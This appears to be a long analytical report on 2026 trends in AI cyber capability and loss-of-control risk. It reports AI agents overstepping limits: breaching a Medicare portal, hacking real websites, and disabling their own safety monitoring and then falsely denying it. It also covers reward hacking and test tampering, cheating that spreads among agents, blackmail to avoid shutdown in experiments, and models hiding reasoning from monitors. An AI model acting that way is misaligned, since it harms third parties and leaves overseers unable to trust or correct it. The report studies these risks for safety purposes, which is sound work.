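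In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt.

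Six tasks are too few to show how much further the models could go. Agents may tend to solve a hacking task on every run or on none, as they did with METR's software tasks. If so, a model able to solve only 80 per cent of all long tasks would solve all six in a random sample about a quarter of the time. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on little more than a third of the suite and relied on estimates for the rest.

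AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old models with new ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, solved its one remaining long task every time once AISI removed the limit. Newer models benefit most from more tokens, so the published trend probably understates how much more a well-funded attacker can now do.

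### A complete attack in 32 steps

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's range "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table shows how successive models did. GPT-4o could use up to 10 million tokens per run and the later models up to 100 million, but GPT-4o stopped making progress long before its limit.

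| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 2 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | not given | 3 in 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | not given | 6 in 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covered an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) and reported three complete attacks in ten attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which completed six in ten. Organisations in Anthropic's programme received the newer version, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some people who said that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 had been looking at results for the early one.

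With ten runs each, the improvement from three successes to six could be luck. If both versions had the same underlying success rate, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18 per cent of the time. Results from another AISI range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, make luck a less likely explanation. The early version never completed it, while the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts. The potential for harm can apparently change noticeably between versions of one model, without a new release.

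Average progress rose by five or six steps from each Claude model to the next, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten runs. Part of this difference arises because a complete attack requires success at every step, so the chances of success multiply. If the risk of failure were the same at every step, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22 per cent of its runs, and one that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46 per cent. Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview had these averages but did worse, finishing none and three in ten of their runs respectively.

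A likely reason is that runs tend to stop at a few difficult steps. AISI saw this with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A model can raise its average by reaching the next difficult step more often, but it cannot finish until it can get past the last one. Small samples could also explain the shortfall, since a model that succeeds 22 per cent of the time has about a one in twelve chance of failing ten runs in a row.

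The range is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Anterola and colleagues, who use the range to measure AI hacking ability, also note that the entry point is fixed. If attackers got into one network in five, for example, a 60 per cent chance of completing the rest of the attack would give them an overall chance of 12 per cent.

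Even a low success rate may matter because attempts are cheap. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker who can afford thousands of runs against different targets does not need most of them to succeed.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Hacking into software usually takes at least two abilities: finding a flaw and developing a way to exploit it. Epoch AI examined the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was a leap in either. It assessed exploitation with its Cyber ECI, which combined about 15 benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

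A forecaster who had extended that trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, but it appeared in April. The abilities measured by the index were already rising, so the forecast would have been wrong about the date.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure, because models already score close to the maximum on most available tests. Epoch AI instead counted serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations. The number was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for such work, so the increase could reflect much more searching rather than an improvement in models' ability to find flaws.

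Some evidence suggests that older models could already find many of these flaws. A startup reported that even small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious, both of which save people time.

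In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argued that Mythos was roughly on trend given its size and the time since earlier models, yet had made AI hacking "quite scary". On that view, harm could cross a threshold without a break in the trend, because steady progress had carried the model past the point where existing defences were adequate. Epoch AI similarly expected that if such capabilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

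### A harder network and real software

By summer 2026 The Last Ones was almost too easy for the best models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 completed almost the whole attack on average. AISI had meanwhile built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way through.

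AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The success rate on this range rose from 0 to 100 per cent between one OpenAI model and its successor, a much larger change than on The Last Ones.

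According to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI, which built the range, had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". AISI's surprise, despite years of data on steadily rising skill, is evidence that a good trend line does not necessarily show when a particular task will become possible. Still, Sol's partial progress on the range might have given more warning than the number of attacks it completed.

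The test was easier than an attack on a real company. No security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also off, so the result measures the model's capability rather than what the public can get it to do. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing power. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

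The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real, up-to-date software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* groups its 226 challenges by how difficult the company expected them to be.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
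| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Separate skill: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Separate skill: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Separate skill: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Overall, Astra solved 86 of the challenges on real systems and Sol solved 34. This is a large improvement, but much less abrupt than the change from never succeeding to always succeeding on Zero Energy, which is expected when the targets are varied. Harm across many real organisations should increase more like the results on Irregular's 226 challenges than like those on a single range, unless most of the organisations share the same weakness.

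Irregular's predictions of difficulty did not match AI performance very reliably. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra solved a larger share of the hard ones than of the medium ones. Human judgement of difficulty may therefore be a poor guide to which real targets will become vulnerable first.

Evasion, the last row of the table, matters most for attacks on defended networks, and it hardly improved while every other skill did. So even within hacking, abilities do not all rise together. If an attack required one task of each of the three separate kinds, and the scores were the chances of success, the overall chance of success would rise only from 41 to 52 per cent, and it could rise no further until evasion improved. AISI's ranges cannot show how much weak evasion limits a real attack, because models are not penalised there for making no effort to hide.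 AISI said in spring that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would test this directly.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical for hacking as well as for biology. A model reaches Critical in hacking if, without a person guiding it, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in hacking for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra.

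OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated on 1 September that the model meets the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the finding two days later, when the company released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. In under four weeks, OpenAI had gone from being unable to rule out the danger to finding that it was present. In biology, companies have acted on the same kind of doubt without resolving it. This is probably because an evaluator can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works, but nobody could responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

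OpenAI based its decision on benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a similar test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol while using far fewer tokens. In the expert assessments, it found previously unknown flaws in a heavily protected browser and operating system and developed working ways to exploit them.

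Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two organisations may mean different things by a hardened system, but they disagree about the condition that separates Critical from High. OpenAI's definition requires success against *many* such systems, and its public account describes only one browser and one operating system. The evidence for a large increase in ability is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model reached the Critical threshold.

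The decision can't be checked against other companies' policies. Anterola and colleagues found that neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of Critical. Google DeepMind has a single threshold, similar to High, and Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having set a firm threshold for it.

### Single discoveries in cryptography

An intruder has to break into each network separately, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. This variety among targets usually makes total harm rise gradually. It gives much less protection against attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, because a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm affects everyone who uses it.

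In July 2026 Anthropic described one such discovery in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and proposed as an American standard. For a key with 128 bits of strength, this would cut the work of breaking it from about $2^{128}$ operations to $2^{64}$, a factor of about 18 billion billion. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The model worked for 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computation.

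Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no damage and probably prevented some. If someone had found the same weakness in a widely used algorithm, the potential for harm would have jumped that day without any change in the model's general capability. Such discoveries become more likely as models become more capable, perhaps fairly smoothly, but the harm depends on whether anyone makes the discovery and who does.

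A case closer to that danger followed on 5 December, when *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected.

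Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that several leading models may become able to do so at about the same level of capability. If so, keeping one company's findings secret gives organisations only limited time to respond. Responding also takes longer than fixing an ordinary software flaw, because organisations have to replace an algorithm wherever they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more expertise than most, aim to finish their own move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

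### Recorded flaws and actual attacks

Attacks increased later than ability did. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that warnings of a surge in hacking looked exaggerated. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. The situation was similar in early November, but the head of the NCSC expected a sharp increase, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

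Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. Attackers were using cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, along with software originally made for testing defences. This is consistent with the forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

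The delay is partly due to limited access to the best models. AISI estimated in summer 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. With that lag, open models would match the closed frontier of April 2026 between August and November, although AISI warned that they might not repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The best open model in AISI's test, GLM-5.2, got only about a third of the way through The Last Ones on average. If attackers were using similar models, attacks began rising before their tools could complete an intrusion alone, so a model's first complete attack is a poor marker of when harm begins.

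Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, and found that the share exploited by attackers stayed near 1.4 per cent. Because the total more than doubled, that steady share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 the year before.

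That doubling does not mean twice as much harm, because attackers may use one flaw against thousands of organisations and another against only one. Most of the newly recorded flaws also existed before anyone found them, so finding and repairing them makes software safer. But repairs have been slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public list, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent were marked as fixed. The rest are a danger if attackers find them independently, which becomes more likely as similar models spread.

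The largest theft of the autumn depended little on new AI abilities. In late October hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only novelty was the tool, which belonged to Binance. More capable AI may therefore add to harm by giving attackers new tools to hijack, even if they have no advanced model themselves.

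Estimates of the total cost of cybercrime are too uncertain to show how much AI has added. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their illustrative figure for the harm AI could add, $67.9 billion, is about 14 per cent of the central estimate and too small to detect within that range. Losses reported to the FBI, $16.6 billion in 2024, are more precise but much less complete. The Binance theft equals 38 per cent of that sum, so a single successful attack could change the annual figure more than a large increase in ordinary crime.

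## Loss of control: ability, inclination and oversight

In loss of control, the harm comes from a system acting against its operators' intentions, whereas in a network attack that uses AI, people supply the motive and choose the target. General capability alone therefore cannot produce loss of control. The system must be able to act on its own and covertly, it must be inclined to do so, and oversight must fail to stop it.

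For a single opportunity, the chance of serious harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = i \times a \times f$$

where $i$ is the chance that the system is inclined to take the opportunity, $a$ is the chance that it is then able to carry out the action, and $f$ is the chance that oversight fails. Suppose $i$ is 1 in 1,000 and the other two are 1 in 10, which makes the overall chance 1 in 100,000. If a new model doubles all three, the chance rises eightfold, to 1 in 12,500. If better training instead cuts $i$ to a tenth while $a$ and $f$ double, the chance falls to 1 in 250,000. The risk can therefore fall as capability rises, even if two of the three factors only ever increase.

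In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic takes a similar approach to misalignment, which roughly means behaviour that the developer would object to if it fully understood what the model was doing. *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the company multiplies the probability that a kind of misalignment exists by the expected harm if it does, and by the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone knows how to measure its terms.

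An inclination to act against operators' intentions can be a habit of finishing the task whatever the rules say, without any hostility. thezvi also reports Nate Soares's point that a system could do harm through carelessness, for example by sloppily starting other AI agents, which could be misaligned even if the first system was not.

### Covert ability and oversight

The ability to work alone has grown with general capability, as the rising time horizons for software and hacking tasks show. The ability to act covertly matters because it could help an AI system evade oversight. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

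*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let AISI monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it does write. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence for the link between lower pretraining loss and better unwritten reasoning.

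Of the three factors, covert ability therefore has the best evidence of rising with general capability. This link also strengthens the case for a limit on pretraining loss. Such a limit would hold back unwritten reasoning, even if it pushed companies towards reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so we don't know whether the limit would reduce the risk overall.

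Oversight also depends on how careful people are. thezvi notes that one of Anthropic's evaluations gave models unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that in three incidents the models hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI. If each incident was a single run, hacking occurred about once in 47,000 runs, and a test of 1,000 runs would have had a 2 per cent chance of revealing it.

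Human attention also limits oversight. According to thezvi, Anthropic filters the alerts from its internal monitors before people read them, which cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two cases the filter also discarded most of the genuine detections. Staff then review on the order of 50 records of agents' work a week. If the agents did twice as much work and the number of reviewers stayed the same, people would review half as large a share of it.

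Companies also have reasons to supervise more capable models less. The online notes *Reckless Agentic Behavior* call it a paradox that Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as both the best-aligned model it had released and the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. The risk was greater because the model's skill meant any bad action could do more damage, it tended to choose complicated methods that people find hard to follow, and it was most useful with little supervision. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

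Expected harm can rise even when a new model behaves better than the old one. Suppose the new model misbehaves a fifth as often per task, but its operators give it ten times as much unsupervised work and each incident does twice as much damage. Expected harm would then be four times as high.

### Inclination across models

Rates of misbehaviour in models have not followed a single trend. Ren and colleagues found that several measures of behaviour correlated only weakly with capability among models from 2024 and earlier. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

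According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, which makes its better behaviour harder to interpret. In an unfinished Anthropic experiment that thezvi describes, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores, after which it cheated more often wherever it could identify a grader. When they presented a coding test openly as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often reasoned that the test called for honest behaviour. The same change of wording made no significant difference to the version without this training. A lower rate of misbehaviour can therefore mean that a model is less inclined to misbehave, better at recognising tests, or both.

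Evaluators have measured *reward hacking* more than most kinds of misbehaviour. A model reward hacks when it gets a passing score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, describes how coding agents write the expected answers into their programs or tamper with the tests. Some do so after being told not to, and mention the instruction in their reasoning. MIRI cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes in one benchmark included an explicit written justification. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can catch this kind of cheating, but they will catch less of it if models come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

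The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for hazards, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In four reports dated between 12 and 18 November 2026, the rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

Gray Swan has tested 20 models in this way. These four are too few to show how cheating varies with a capability index, but both OpenAI models cheated far less than either Google model, so differences between developers probably matter. If they do, a general capability score is a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

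### Consistent and random errors

Even a model that often misbehaves may not pursue any particular goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether more capable models fail consistently, as if they had the wrong aim, or at random. They ran models many times on the same questions and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

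Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. A model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error due to variance. It ranges from 0, when the model always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, when its mistakes are all random.

On multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests, models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. The effect of model size depended on task difficulty. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the trend for hard questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they apparently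 learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

A model's incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, can rise even as the model becomes less erratic overall. Suppose its total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the share due to variance rises from a quarter to a half. The random part of the error then halves, from 0.10 to 0.05, while the consistent part falls from 0.30 to 0.05.

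Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, a model would struggle to sustain a long covert plan, because one random mistake could ruin or expose it. But they tested 2025 models on tasks with clear right answers. They also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting consistent errors, such as reward hacking, could come to dominate as other errors shrink.

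The randomness may also be temporary, because developers have a reason to remove it. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is usually impossible for real actions because they often cannot be undone, but the researchers expect other forms of error correction to reduce incoherence too. Making agents more reliable in this way would also make them pursue any wrong aims more consistently.

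### Misbehaviour that waits for a chance of success

Some researchers expect loss of control to have a late, sharp threshold because a capable system with a bad aim would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. Suppose success is worth $G$ to such a system, getting caught costs it $L$, and its chance of success is $p$. Acting is worthwhile only if $pG > (1-p)L$, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

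If a system's loss from getting caught is nine times its gain from success, it acts only when its chance of success exceeds 90 per cent. As its ability improves, that chance might rise gradually from 10 to 89 per cent without the system making any attempts, but at 91 per cent it would take every opportunity. The number of attempts would jump even though neither the system's ability nor its aim had changed suddenly.

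thezvi makes this argument in response to Anthropic's report. A system attempts a strategy either because the strategy might work and is worth the risk, or because the system is not smart enough to see that it will fail. The change from good to bad behaviour might therefore come well after a system gains the ability to do harm. thezvi compares it to people who have only one chance at something, and who often wait until they are cornered or have overwhelming evidence that they will succeed.

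But real systems misjudge their chances, and their mistakes could provide a warning. In the table, a system is assumed to act whenever it estimates its chance of success at more than 90 per cent, and its errors in estimating that chance are assumed to follow a bell curve. The typical error is 40 percentage points for the poor judge and 20 for the better judge.

| True chance of success | Attempts per 10,000 opportunities, poor judge | Attempts per 10,000 opportunities, better judge |
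|---|---|---|
| 10% | 230 | Fewer than 1 |
| 50% | 1,590 | 230 |
| 70% | 3,090 | 1,590 |
| 90% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

When the true chance of success is 10 per cent, a system with poor judgement makes about 230 attempts and nine in ten of them fail, which gives developers plenty of evidence. Better judgement alone removes nearly all of those attempts. The developers would see behaviour improve and might credit their training, although the system's aim had not changed. If its chance of success then rose to 90 per cent, it would act on half of its opportunities. Visible misbehaviour would therefore fall almost to zero and then rise steeply, which is neither monotonic nor smooth.

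One reply is that the threshold depends on the stakes. The penalty for being caught cheating on a coding test is small. If it is a quarter of the value of success, the formula gives a threshold of 20 per cent. A system that weighed risks this way should cheat on small things long before it tried anything catastrophic. Current models do cheat on small things, but they may have learned to do so in training without weighing risks. And a model that has stopped cheating on small things might still take a much larger opportunity.

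Differences in opportunity could also make the rise more gradual, as differences among attackers do in misuse, because some systems would get a good chance earlier than others. This effect may be weaker for loss of control, because many thousands of copies of one model can run at once with the same inclinations and much the same judgement. A large number of them might therefore cross the threshold together after a single update.

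A further reply, which *making sense of the misalignment risk model* attributes to Anthropic, is that a model trying to cause reversible harm within the company would probably need several attempts, that many of these would take place where monitors were watching, and that staff would detect at least one and respond. If monitors had an independent 5 per cent chance of catching each attempt, they would have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one in 100. The reply is therefore stronger for persistent, clumsy misbehaviour than for a system that waits for one good opportunity. thezvi adds that the relevant misbehaviour may look like the kinds that developers already see and tolerate.

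### What a clean record is worth

Much of Anthropic's case depends on its claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. If the claim is true, a model with a dangerous inclination would probably have revealed it, so not having seen such an inclination is evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other conclusions fail if the claim is false.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its model has a dangerous inclination. If testing would detect that inclination 90 per cent of the time, a clean result cuts the estimate to about 0.5 per cent. If testing would detect it only 20 per cent of the time, a clean result leaves the estimate at about 4 per cent. The remaining risk therefore rises as detection becomes less likely, even if every new model passes the same tests.

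The evidence about monitoring matters because models' ability to act covertly can rise smoothly with capability, gradually making clean evaluation results less informative even though the results stay the same. The only visible sign may be that evaluators get worse at detecting misbehaviour they have deliberately planted or trained into a model.

According to thezvi, the August report also raises the concern that relevant abilities and propensities will suddenly change with scale. thezvi shares this concern and expects tipping points. In the report, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and retroactively changed its February rating to "low". thezvi would be inclined to call the current risk medium. The report covers only models that existed by 15 July 2026, so its rating does not include the risk from a later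 model that has passed a tipping point.

### The incidents of 2026

The incidents behind that change are the best evidence so far that some warning signs may precede loss of control. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian portal for Medicare data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September, and the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

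Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A model does not need to be near the frontier to act outside its instructions. In one of the cases, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

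Government evaluators had the same problem. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most evaluations around the start of October.

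Most of these agents seem to have been pursuing their assigned tasks with too little regard for limits. thezvi takes a similar view of the OpenAI failures that led to a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and describes most of the harm as incidental. Two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October are harder to explain. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

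Simulations have produced more deliberate misconduct. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues earlier reported that models in experiments blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Their newer case studies include agents that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Researchers constructed these high-stakes scenarios, so the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they would at work.

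These cases count against the simplest version of the late threshold, in which no model misbehaves until it can succeed. In 2026, models from several developers misbehaved, often clumsily and with little effect, and companies changed their practices as a result. But these cases give only partial warning. An agent ignoring limits to finish a task is little evidence of whether a later system would hide a different aim. The number of published cases also depends on how hard companies look, so it cannot show whether misbehaviour is becoming more common. Developers also learned of several incidents only weeks or months later, which would be too late if the harm were irreversible.

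### Cheating that spreads between agents

Inclination can also change sharply without any change in the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, whose models stayed fixed. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

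Seven per cent of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

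Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, since changing only the label on the same cheat changed how often they copied it. Agents can also learn a working method from the record, which could explain why they copied rejected cheats.

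The larger a team of agents, the more likely it is that at least one will start cheating. If each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to cheat on a task, the chance that at least one does is 1.6 per cent in a team of 16, 23 per cent in a team of 256 and over 99 per cent in a team of 5,000. A behaviour too rare to appear in most tests of a single agent could therefore be almost certain to appear in a large team, and could then spread.

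How far cheating spreads depends on contact between agents. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. If each contact with a cheater led to a new cheat 44 per cent of the time, two contacts per agent would produce 0.88 new cheaters for each existing one, and cheating would die out. Three contacts would produce 1.32, and cheating would grow. The arithmetic is the same as in Yudkowsky and Soares's chain reaction, except that here the number of connections between agents crosses the threshold.

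That calculation simplifies what happened in the real networks. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, too few to explain cheating by 11 per cent of a network, so some of the cheating probably began independently. Seeing honest teammates fail may have contributed. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

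Vaid also found limits to the spread. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating in the networks stayed at 12 per cent after three rounds. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. This difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Every task involved programming with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often such outbreaks would begin in ordinary use.

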